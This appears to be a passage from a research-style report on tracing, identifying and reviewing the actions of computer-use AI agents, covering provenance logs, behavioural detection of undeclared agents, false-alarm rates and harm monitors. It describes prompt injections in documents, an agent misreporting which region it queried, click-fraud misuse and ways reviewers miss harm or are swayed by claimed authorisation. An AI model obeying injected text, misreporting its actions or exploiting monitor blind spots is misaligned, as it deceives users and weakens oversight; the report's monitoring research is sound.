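| Input route | Synthetic input, accessibility action, shell command or another route | How did the action reach the application? |
| Target element | Application, window or page, and control | What did the agent act on? |
| Data reference | File number and hash, clipboard number or database record | Which data did it use or move? |
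| Observed effect | Values before and after, and the source of the check | What changed? |
| Handover | Start, end and the person who took control | Was a person or the agent in control? |
| Link status | Observed, declared, inferred or unknown, for each link | How far can an investigator rely on each answer? |

A timestamp isn't always enough to put events in order. Leno and colleagues define a log as a sequence in which each event is later than the one before, but two programs can easily give events the same millisecond timestamp. If two computers' clocks are out of sync, their timestamps can also put events in the wrong order. Sequence numbers fix the order within one program's log, but the order of events from different computers may still be unknown.

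*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a file for the agent and principal fields, which the system writes at the start of each run. It contains the agent's version, who delegated the work, the permissions granted and the chain of principals. At each step, the agent then adds its own account of what it intended, found and concluded.

That account is declared evidence, so Vispute and Kadam add independent monitors that log tool calls, shell commands and file changes where the agent can't alter them. In their example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region but sends a request for Ashburn. The record would mark Montreal as declared and Ashburn as observed. The monitors don't cover mouse clicks, and Vispute and Kadam say testing across different kinds of work is still under way.

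Two runs can contain identical actions taken for different reasons. A task number therefore shows which instruction was active, but not whether the action served it.

The effect field needs a value from before the action as well as one from after it. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe TaskVM, which has a separate model check the screen instead of accepting an agent's report that it has finished. The check has two parts:

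Valid(T) ⇔ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

TaskVM counts a task as valid only if the screen shows the values the user wanted and the protected values haven't changed. Moving a meeting, for instance, shouldn't cancel a flight. TaskVM also requires evidence that the agent made the change, since the right value may have been there all along. It checks only what appears on the screen, so it would miss a change in a window that nobody opened.

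### A worked example

The people, companies and times in this example are invented. Harlow, a customer of Alice's company, emails her a spreadsheet of the quantities it expects to order. Alice tells the agent on her computer to enter the figures in the customer database and then send a delivery report through Harlow's supplier portal, a website where its suppliers submit documents.

The agent works in Alice's Windows session. The computer records file activity but not interface events. Alice was editing another spreadsheet, prices.xlsx, earlier and left it open. The spreadsheet program automatically saves open files every few minutes, and a sync program copies the folder containing prices.xlsx to the company's file-sharing service.

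An investigator has corrected all the times to one clock:

| Time | Record | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02:00 | Action log | Instruction from Alice's account; task 18 starts |
| 10:03:05 | Action log | Agent copies four cells from forecast.xlsx; clipboard number 881 |
| 10:03:12 | Action log | Agent pastes into Harlow's page in the database; clipboard number 881 |
| 10:03:15 | Customer database | Alice changed four quantities for Harlow |
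| 10:03:50 | Action log | Agent clicks "Export report" |
| 10:03:53 | Computer's file records | Browser writes delivery-report.pdf |
| 10:04:10 | Action log | Portal asks for a login; a person takes control |
| 10:05:02 | Supplier portal | Alice logged in |
| 10:05:20 | Action log | Control returns to the agent |
| 10:05:38 | Computer's file records | Spreadsheet program saves prices.xlsx |
| 10:05:41 | Action log | Agent selects delivery-report.pdf and clicks "Submit" |
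| 10:05:42 | Computer's file records | Browser reads delivery-report.pdf |
| 10:05:43 | Supplier portal | Alice uploaded delivery-report.pdf |
| 10:05:44 | Sync program's log | Uploaded prices.xlsx |
| 10:05:45 | File-sharing service | Alice changed prices.xlsx |

Each record is incomplete or misleading by itself. The action log covers the agent's clicks but has a 70-second gap from when a person was in control. It doesn't show whether the database accepted the figures, and it has no entry for prices.xlsx. The customer database names Alice and gives no source for the new quantities.

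The supplier portal attributes both the login and the upload to Alice, although a person logged in and the agent apparently did the upload. The computer's file records show which program handled each file, but not who was using the program. The file-sharing service's records alone suggest that Alice changed prices.xlsx at 10:05:45. The sync program's log corrects the account of how the file was changed, but doesn't identify who edited it.

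Together, the records support these links:

| Link | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to task 18 | Declared | The harness assigned the number when the instruction arrived |
| Copied cells to pasted text | Observed | The harness logged the copy, the paste and an unchanged clipboard number |
| Paste to new quantities | Inferred | All four values match, and the change followed three seconds later |
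| Export click to delivery-report.pdf | Inferred | The browser wrote the file three seconds later, with no other export nearby |
| Person at the login page to Alice | Inferred | The person knew her password |
| "Submit" click to the portal's upload | Inferred | The browser read the selected file, and the portal received one of that name |
| Sync program to the upload of prices.xlsx | Observed | The program logged its own transfer |
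| Author of the last edit to prices.xlsx | Unknown | The records fit either Alice or the agent |

The investigator can reasonably conclude that the agent entered Harlow's figures and uploaded the delivery report. Alice's instruction covered both actions. Her login is weaker evidence of approval, because it gave the agent access to the portal but doesn't show that she had seen the report. To check whether the report contains Harlow's figures, the investigator would have to open the PDF and look for the four quantities, since the export entry doesn't list the PDF's contents.

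The file prices.xlsx was uploaded three seconds after the agent clicked "Submit", so a rule that matches each event to the nearest click would attribute the upload to the agent. The sync program's log shows that the click didn't cause the upload, but it doesn't show whether the agent changed the file.

At least three explanations fit the records. Alice may have made the edit before 10:02, and the program may not have saved it until later. She may instead have made it while she had control of the computer. Or the agent may have changed a cell by mistake at about 10:03, while using the same spreadsheet program to copy Harlow's figures. The file was saved after control returned to the agent, but that is weak evidence that the agent made the edit, because the save could have been automatic.

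Comparing the old and new versions of prices.xlsx might help show whether the agent or Alice made the edit. The agent is more likely if the only change was a stray copy of Harlow's four quantities, and Alice is more likely if the change corrected a price she had discussed with a colleague. Either answer would still be an inference, so unless Alice remembers making the change, the record should also keep the edit's task as unknown.

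## Recognising an agent that does not identify itself

In the Harlow example, the supplier portal had no access to the agent's action log, so it recorded the upload as Alice's. Websites can accept signed requests from agents, but signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that don't sign. When one of these agents visits, a website has to infer what is operating the browser from how the visitor behaves and how the browser connects.

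Three studies from 2026 tested such inferences. Each used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new sessions into groups. Two reported perfect or nearly perfect scores, but the details of their tests make those scores much less impressive.

### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at an address containing ten random characters, so the researchers knew which person or agent had produced each session. A script in the pages recorded typing, scrolling, clicks and pointer movement.

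They tested seven agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, and 56 students supplied 546 more on their own computers. (Three attempts at each of three tasks would make 504, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Typing speed separated the students from every agent that pressed individual keys:

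| Visitor | Mean time between keys | Mean time each key was down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

The students also typed much less regularly, with a standard deviation of 79 ms in the time between keys, compared with less than 1 ms for each of these agents. Claude typed this way only when instructed to type, and otherwise filled a field in one step. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text.

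Some habits pointed to a particular agent. Skyvern often typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning. ChatGPT Agent pasted with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Corrections were less useful for telling people from agents, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did.

Skyvern and Manus mostly scrolled by jumping straight to an element, which suggests they found it in the page's structure. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in separate steps, as an agent might if it had to look at each new screenshot. Browser Use did both. People generally scrolled for longer and less evenly, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further than the students on average.

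The clearest difference was in how the pointer reached its target. The students' pointers followed continuous, curved paths, while an agent's pointer jumped there in a single movement immediately before the click.

Pauses between actions can also reveal an agent, because it often has to wait for its model to choose the next step. Kang and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini both worked at a steady pace, but Claude was fast and Gemini was slow. ChatGPT acted in short bursts with long pauses between them, and 7 of its 30 runs lasted about 700 seconds.

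### Clues in the connection

A website's server can collect other clues without running a script in the page. When a browser connects, it proposes settings for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It then sends headers, short lines of information that accompany each request.

Kang and colleagues found that 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of headers that an ordinary browser wouldn't send. They also found that the headers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified the browser as headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Few people browse that way, so these headers are good evidence of automation, but not of which agent is responsible.

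Connection clues often reflect the computer rather than the agent. The six agents fell into two groups based on the order in which their browsers listed preferred encryption methods, but Kang and colleagues think this reflects the processors of the machines that ran them. Browser fingerprints, which combine details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac.

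These clues are likely to be weakest for an agent that runs as an extension in Alice's usual browser. Her browser would connect as it normally does, with her own screen size and fonts, so the server might have nothing unusual to detect.

### Scores in controlled tests

Both studies report F1, which combines recall (here, the share of an agent's sessions that the classifier found) with precision, the share of sessions labelled as that agent that really came from it:

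F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means the classifier found every session and made no false identifications. The figures below are averages over the groups in each study.

| Features | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.822 | Not tested separately |
| Request timing | Not tested | 0.852 |
| TLS | Not tested | 0.744 |
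| Headers | Not tested | 0.790 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| All features | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features to tell whether a trial came from a person or from one of seven agents. They used 80% of the trials for training and the rest for testing.

Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern, with 30 runs each, and 30 people. They used five page designs:

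- an email form with a button that might or might not work
- a scrolling panel with a button at the bottom
- a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel
- a quiz in which the visible answers don't match their labels in the page's code
- a button that responds after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds

The agents behaved differently on the seven pages, three of which were versions of the same form. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer, and Skyvern filled in the form without pressing any keys. Behaviour also distinguished Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections were so similar that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from TLS or headers alone.

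The 100% accuracy applies to the six agents and the people. The researchers also collected visits by three traditional web crawlers, but these don't run page scripts, so they left no behaviour to score.

Some of that accuracy may come from the test itself. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the delayed-button page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened. It could therefore have learned to recognise these agents partly by the missing visit, which would not help on another website. The human sessions came from the researchers' own laptop, to keep participants' network addresses private, so the connection features for humans may partly describe that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to identify the source of a connection, F1 fell from 0.744 to 0.711 for TLS and from 0.790 to 0.741 for headers, while the behavioural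 score stayed at 1.000.

Recognition was weaker early in a visit. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' full set of features had an F1 score of just over 0.6, and request timing alone scored around 0.3. In the other study, scores levelled off after about one minute with all features and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour would often get its most reliable result only as the agent was leaving. By then, the site may be able to label an upload in its log but not stop it.

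Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with the free service from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. They turned on both of its controls for AI bots and sent the seven agents to the site again. Their classifier detected all seven, while Cloudflare detected and fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet, which were working in browsers on the researchers' computers, still finished their tasks.

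Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so the service probably recognised Manus because it identified itself. The comparison is good evidence that a website shouldn't rely on this free service to find undeclared agents. It doesn't show how Cloudflare's paid products would perform, and it favours the researchers' classifier, which had trained on the same seven agents visiting the same website.

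### The model and the product

These two studies identify products. Browser Use is one product, but its users can choose between models from several companies. The same model can also run in several products, each with its own harness.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the model behind an agent. They ran 14 models through one harness, Midscene.js, on tasks on the live Wikipedia and Amazon websites. A page script recorded the agents' actions, and the researchers calculated 41 features from them, such as the average pause between clicks and how far down a page the agent scrolled. The features that measured pauses were the most informative.

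The classifier's average F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The study's headline figure of 96% is for its most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score was between 66% and 75%.

The classifier's scores depended heavily on the harness. For six of the models, the researchers also collected sessions with Browser Use as the harness. A classifier trained and tested on the same harness scored around 0.8. One trained on Midscene.js and tested on Browser Use, or the reverse, scored between 0.10 and 0.21, when guessing would give about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had learned how a model behaves in a particular harness, so an investigator can't use a fingerprint of Claude from one product to recognise it in another.

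For tracking, knowing the product is usually more useful than knowing the model, because the product determines where an action log might be and who could supply it. Identifying the model could help explain an error, but it also creates a risk for the agent's user. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile website could recognise the model and choose a prompt injection known to work on it.

Their method assumes a site has already established that the visitor is an agent. They included no human sessions, so their scores don't measure how often the method would mistake a person for an agent.

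### New tasks, websites and versions

Recognition gets worse when an agent does something that wasn't in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. With all features it stayed above 0.93, but this may overstate how well the classifier would work on a real website, which would receive visits from thousands of different computers. The locally run agents used the same few computers for every task, so the browser fingerprint could still identify them.

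Changing the website had an even larger effect in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia sessions had an F1 of 0.30 on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon sessions had an F1 of 0.26 on Wikipedia. A website operator who wants to recognise agents would therefore need to collect labelled examples on their own pages. The examples would also need to cover a wide range of tasks. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) covers ten tasks, including dragging and infinite scrolling, but all 1,025 of its agent sessions come from Claude operating Chrome.

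Agents also change with new versions. None of the three studies trained a classifier on one version of a product and tested it on the next, but differences between the first two studies suggest that such a classifier could fail. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Skyvern typed up to 20 characters of each entry. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a more recent ChatGPT agent entered text one character at a time, and Skyvern pressed no keys. The settings and tasks also differed, so a new version may not be the only reason. A rule that "ChatGPT pastes and Skyvern types" would have failed for both agents in the second study. Deliberately making an agent imitate people can weaken these signals further.

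New agents are harder still to recognise. The product classifiers must put every session in one of their known groups, so they would label an unfamiliar agent as a familiar one or as a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could flag models it hadn't been trained on. They measured the chance that it would rate a session from an unknown model as more unfamiliar than one from a known model; guessing would give 50%. For most models the result was above roughly 60%, and the best was 84%. For Seed-2.0-Lite, which was easy to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it, the result was below 50% on three of the four sets of tasks.

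### False alerts in real traffic

Even a detector that kept its accuracy outside the laboratory could produce many false alerts, because most visitors to an ordinary website are people. Suppose a website has one million sessions, 1% of them by agents, and its detector catches 99% of the agent sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the human sessions. It would flag 9,900 agent sessions and 9,900 human sessions, so half of its alerts would be false.

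- There are 10,000 agent sessions, and the detector flags 9,900 of them.
- There are 990,000 human sessions, and the detector flags 9,900 of those too.

An alert is therefore right only half the time, although the detector is 99% accurate for both agents and people. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are agents, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is:

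p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on the share of agents and the false-alarm rate. Each row below assumes one million sessions and a 99% detection rate.

| Agents among visitors | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
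| 10% | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Agents supplied about 93% of the trials in Wang and colleagues' data, so false alarms about people could have little effect on the overall scores. The test set also contained only about 109 human trials, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of those trials caused a false alarm, the real rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean almost 30,000 false alerts in the example. For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, the equivalent limit is about 11%. The real rates may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. Each student also supplied several trials, so unless the researchers kept each student's trials together, some students' trials were in both the training and the test data.

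A small test shows how weak a single signal can be on a busy service. Fullstory's *Muse is here. Can you see what it's doing on your site?* describes how one of the company's data scientists sent Muse, a computer-use agent, to buy fruit on a mock shopping site. Fullstory sells software that records visitors' behaviour, and one of its existing signals marks pages where the pointer doesn't move as expected. The signal appeared on 7 of the 8 pages Muse visited, but also in 1,017,795 other sessions that day. Some of those may have been agents too, but 92% of the human sessions in the comparison had the signal on at least one page, since people often leave the mouse alone while they read.

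Combining signals over a whole visit worked better. Fullstory looked at curved pointer movements and at the share of pauses lasting between 0.1 and 2 seconds. That share was about 60% for people and half that for agents, and a chart of the two measures showed separate clusters. But Fullstory describes the work as a tiny experiment. It used only about 25 sessions, which the data scientist had labelled by hand after looking for some that were clearly human and others that resembled Muse. Choosing sessions this way would tend to produce two clusters even if many real sessions fell between them.

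### People who use assistive technology

People who use assistive technology may be especially likely to cause false alerts. Someone who can't see the screen may move through a page using only the keyboard. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, and a screen reader may activate a button without moving the pointer to it. Classifiers that associate people with curved pointer paths and uneven typing could easily mistake these visitors for agents.

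None of the three studies reports a false-alarm rate for this group. A very high rate within the group is possible even if the overall rate is low. If 10,000 of the 990,000 human sessions in the example came from screen-reader users, and the detector flagged half of them, they would account for 5,000 of the 9,900 false alerts. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%.

A website could try to be fairer by detecting assistive technology and exempting the people who use it, but it would be collecting information about disability and would still miss people whose software runs outside the browser. *Broken Access* (2026) reports that a web page can accurately detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension. The study presents this as a security threat because an attacker could use it to pick out blind people as targets.

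Privacy tools can cause similar errors. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), which studies ordinary bots whose browser details contradict each other, reports a low rate of false alarms for real users and finds that some privacy tools can trigger them. It suggests giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, instead of blocking them. This does less harm than a block, but a visual puzzle can still exclude a blind person, and Wang and colleagues note that agents can solve some CAPTCHAs. To keep an accurate record, it would be better to label the session "possible agent" and ask the account's owner about any action that matters.

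A company should also test its detector with people who use screen readers, dictation, switch devices and keyboard navigation, and report the false-alarm rate for each group. Until it does, it has little basis for disciplining an employee or closing an account because of an unusual typing pattern.

### Sessions shared with a person

In the studies, either one agent or one person carried out each session. Real sessions can involve both, as the visit to Harlow's supplier portal did. Any single label a classifier gave that visit would be wrong for part of it.

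Averaging behaviour over a whole session makes it harder to notice when control passes between a person and an agent. If Alice reads a page for ten minutes and an agent then fills in a form in 20 seconds, her scrolling and pointer movement could make up most of the recorded activity, and the form would look like her work. If most of the activity came from the agent instead, the site might blame it for a mistake that Alice made.

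Dividing a shared session into short periods would help, but it leaves less evidence in each one. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 of 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Those figures are for telling 14 models apart, which is harder than telling an agent from a person, so they don't give the accuracy for a shared session. They suggest, though, that a few clicks are often not enough evidence. Fullstory left sessions shared by a person and an agent for a later post.

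Software on Alice's own computer can observe more than a website can. It can list running programs and, on some systems, check whether other software generated a keystroke. Several vendors sell this kind of monitoring. DTEX claims in *AI agent oversight with endpoint behavioral intelligence* that its product separates agent activity from human activity, distinguishes supervised work from fully autonomous work, and traces actions to the prompt and user that started them.

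These claims are plausible for some agents, especially where the software can collect the prompt. But DTEX gives no error rates and describes no test, so a buyer should treat the claims as unverified until someone independent has checked them. A useful trial would include handovers within a session, people using assistive technology, and an agent version released after the vendor last updated its detector.

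### The type of agent and its principal

Suppose the supplier portal's classifier correctly identifies Browser Use as the software that uploaded Harlow's report. The portal could then correct its record from "Alice uploaded delivery-report.pdf" to "Browser Use uploaded delivery-report.pdf from Alice's account". Like a signed request, the new record would identify the agent but not who started it or what they asked for.

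Better fingerprints of this kind wouldn't show whose copy of Browser Use made the upload, because a product classifier relies on different people's copies behaving alike. To identify the principal, the portal would need a delegation record, the agent's action log or other evidence of who gave the instruction.

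## Judging whether recorded behaviour is wrong

An investigator may establish that Alice's agent uploaded budget.xlsx to a shared folder, in a session that Alice started, and still not know whether the upload was wrong. A proper instruction and a deliberate leak can produce the same click, file and entry on the activity page.

### Four causes of one upload

| Cause | Evidence that supports it | What could mislead |
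| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid instruction | Alice's instruction covers this file and this folder, and she had the right to share it | Vague wording, such as "send them the documents" |
| Mistaken click | The agent's earlier steps concern another file, and a screenshot shows that file next to budget.xlsx | The agent's explanation may be wrong |
| Prompt injection | A page or message that the agent read told it to upload the file, and its plan changed afterwards | The text may look like ordinary guidance, or its author may have removed it since |
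| User's misuse | Alice asked for the upload, and she knew that she wasn't allowed to share the file | Someone else may have used her account |

The instruction is usually the best place to start. If it clearly asks for the upload, a mistaken click or an injection is unlikely, and the investigator can check whether Alice was entitled to share the file. The action log won't show this, so the investigator needs the company's rules, the file's permissions and the list of people who can open the folder.

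An agent's actions alone can reveal little about whether its behaviour is harmful. In an example from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user tells an agent to move the user's pictures stealthily, for an unauthorised transfer to Google Drive later. The agent creates a folder called "upload" and copies the pictures into it, as it might for a backup. A monitor given only the commands judged the run harmless, while one also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning judged it malicious.

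If the instruction doesn't cover the upload, the screenshots and the agent's reasoning matter more. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that cause harm after ordinary requests, asks its annotators to separate goal-directed harm from failures such as missing a target on the screen. Alice's agent might have uploaded the budget because it decided the file would support her expense claim, or because it aimed for receipt.pdf and clicked the row below. Either way, the same people could open the budget, but the agent's developer would have a different fault to fix.

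Injections can be hard to tell from valid instructions when the user has told the agent to follow a document. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user wants to download a dataset and refers the agent to a document for the details, which includes a planted instruction to open ten terminal windows. Human annotators labelled the agent's compliance as injection, but an automated reviewer accepted it as part of the download procedure.

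Ning and colleagues call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as helping with the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful step can still be aligned, which helps avoid treating every odd click as a fault. The definition fits misuse less well. If Alice told an agent to leak the budget and it did, the agent would be serving her instruction and would violate only the condition about unauthorised consequences.

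### Click fraud

Many websites earn money each time a visitor clicks an advertisement, so a site's owner can profit by having software do the clicking. This is called click fraud, and a large operation that does it is called a click farm. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website could be running a click farm or testing the site's interface.

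A reviewer has to look at many clicks together to tell whether an agent is testing a site or working for a click farm. Someone testing a site would probably have the agent try various buttons on that site and report errors. A click farm would have it open page after page, click the advertisement on each and leave.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in long runs, steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company responded by adding a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions as it develops.

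Reviewing sequences of actions is still not enough if the work is spread over many accounts. A click farm could make 5,000 clicks from one account or ten clicks from each of 500 accounts. It could also have one agent hand out small jobs to helper agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads each helper's record separately is then no more able to detect misuse than one that reads a conversation one message at a time.

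In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups similar sessions from different accounts and passes a group to a language model when enough weak signs have built up. In simulated traffic, it caught cyberattacks split across sessions earlier than a monitor that read one session at a time, but its advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew. These tests didn't involve agents clicking through screens. Similar sessions also don't prove coordination, since 500 employees of a software-testing company might produce nearly identical clicks.

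### Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic had to deal with this problem when it released computer use in October 2024. Its existing type of monitoring scored interactions one by one, and having people read everything that the classifiers hadn't flagged would have been impractical and bad for privacy. Sumers and colleagues described an additional method in February 2025:

1. **Summarise each interaction.** An interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces in which a model processes text), along with images. A model reduces it to a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
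2. **Summarise the summaries.** Hundreds of them fit into a single request, and they usually all come from one user. The model writes a report on the types of use and possible harms, with references to representative interactions.
3. **Assign a level of harm.** The model's instructions define several levels and give examples. They also tell it to flag obvious harm that isn't on the list, and in this way it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
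4. **Send suspicious cases to a person.** The reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to describe a violation, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

With a click farm, the first step might produce 300 dull summaries of clicks on advertisements. The report in the second step would then describe a user who does almost nothing else. The random sample in the last step helps guard against a misleading report that cites only the interactions that fit its conclusion.

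Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions from real users and internal tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. A summary with minor deficiencies could pass. The post doesn't include the number of summaries, and nobody outside the company checked the ratings.

Those figures cover only the first step. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall use "highly reliable" in practice, but say their quality is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They compared the harm levels with reviewers' judgements but did not publish the error rates. Reviewers also concentrated on users whose reports already looked suspicious, so they would probably not have found a click farm whose reports showed nothing suspicious.

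Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This could mean that misuse was rare or that the method missed some of it. The reports might miss a click farm with 500 accounts, for example, because each report usually covers one user. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across users. Sumers and colleagues describe hierarchical summarisation as early research that needs improvement.

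### Later tests of summaries

Tian and colleagues tested hierarchical summarisation on runs in which agents carried out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Without summaries, their monitors caught 77% of these runs on average. Summaries improved detection by up to 13%, and helped more when the monitor used a newer model. But the researchers measured only the share of harmful runs that a monitor caught, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 100%. Most of the agents worked through a terminal, and no task depended on a pattern across many users.

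Ning and colleagues' study better supports summarising before judging. Their reviewer, DeAction, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. It did better with one short description of each earlier step than with the original screenshots. Descriptions averaged 41 tokens, compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot, and the time per decision fell from 18 seconds to 11.

OpenAI's sequence monitor and Brown and colleagues' grouping method serve similar purposes, but neither can directly replace the other. OpenAI's monitor checks a single run, while the grouping method was built to find attacks that have been split into parts.

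### How often model reviewers are right

OS-Harm, a test published in 2025, has 150 recordings of computer-use agents that people labelled as safe or unsafe. A GPT-4.1 model then judged the same recordings. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, reproduced the published results exactly:

| Type of test | Agreement with people | Harmful runs missed | False alarms on harmless runs |
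| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's misuse | 70% | 15 of 41 | 0 of 9 |
| Prompt injection | 88% | 4 of 12 | 2 of 38 |
| Agent's own misbehaviour | 94% | 3 of 8 | 0 of 42 |
| All | 84% | 22 of 61 | 2 of 89 |

A judge's missed harms and false alarms are much more informative than its rate of agreement with people. On the agent's own misbehaviour, the judge agreed with people on 94% of 50 runs but missed over a third of the harmful ones. Because 42 of the runs were harmless, a judge that called every run harmless would have agreed 84% of the time.

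In this test, a verdict of "harmful" was strong evidence that a run was harmful, but a verdict of "harmless" was only weak evidence that it was not. A company's alerts would be less reliable if harmful runs made up a smaller share of its traffic than in the test.

Reviewers can also judge single actions. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 were misaligned. DeAction, which judges each action before it takes place, missed 232 of the misaligned actions in its most accurate version and wrongly flagged about 86 of the other 1,264. A reviewer working from a finished recording might do better because they can see each action's effect.

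DeAction was much worse at naming the cause. It was right 96% of the time when it attributed a misaligned action to injected instructions, but only 41% of the time when it attributed one to a harmful error by the agent, because it often confused such errors with injections or harmless distractions. It would be worth following up when DeAction suggests an injection, but a person would need to check any finding that the agent had made a harmful error. The test had no category for misuse by the user.

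Other evaluations concern success instead of harm. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer whose verdicts on whether web tasks had succeeded matched people's in 81% of 140 recordings and 88% of another 106. It rarely passed a failed run but rejected about three in ten successful ones. It separates avoidable errors, such as choosing the wrong product, from obstacles, such as an item being sold out. It also checks for side effects that nobody requested. An investigator could use the same distinctions when deciding whether an agent was at fault.

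Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which uses 931 phone recordings, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the task had succeeded. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the model's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it described a failure they had missed. Some may also have deferred to a confident explanation. A company should therefore have people record their own verdict before they see the model's.

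*iOSWorld* (2026) compared several models as reviewers of 128 phone recordings and found that larger ones agreed with people no more closely than smaller ones, and that one rejected too many runs. Long recordings are particularly difficult to review, according to *OSWorld-Pro*, because the reviewer may have to work out the purpose of each of several hundred steps. A company needs to measure how often its reviewer misses harm or raises a false alarm on recordings of its own agents' work.

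### Harm that the recording does not show

Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a presentation to the group its user named. The recording looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company. A reviewer would discover this only by looking up the group's members. Alice's shared folder could have the same problem.

One study compared a model that read only the recording with one that could inspect the computer or website afterwards but never saw the recording. Of 66 harms from staged shell and browser attacks, the model that read the recording caught 35, and the two models caught 62 between them.

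The gain was smaller on OS-Harm. The recording reviewer, which used a DeepSeek model this time, caught 41 of the 61 harmful runs, and the pair caught 47. False alarms rose from 6 to 15 among 86 harmless runs. The recording was still necessary because in eight cases the agent complied with a harmful instruction without leaving any damage to find.

In the OS-Harm tests, a single model given both kinds of evidence caught fewer harms than the two separate reviewers together. It also made about half as many checks of the system as the model without the recording. Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the verdicts separate and treating a disagreement as a reason for further review.

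Their tests also suggest that wording can sway a reviewer. When they added text to the task saying that the work was authorised, without changing the agent's command or its effect, the reviewer that used the recording caught one of six harmful runs, down from four. The reviewer that inspected the system caught all six both times. With so few runs, the drop could be chance. Still, a statement in the prompt that the work is authorised shouldn't count as proof, since anyone who can write the prompt can add one.

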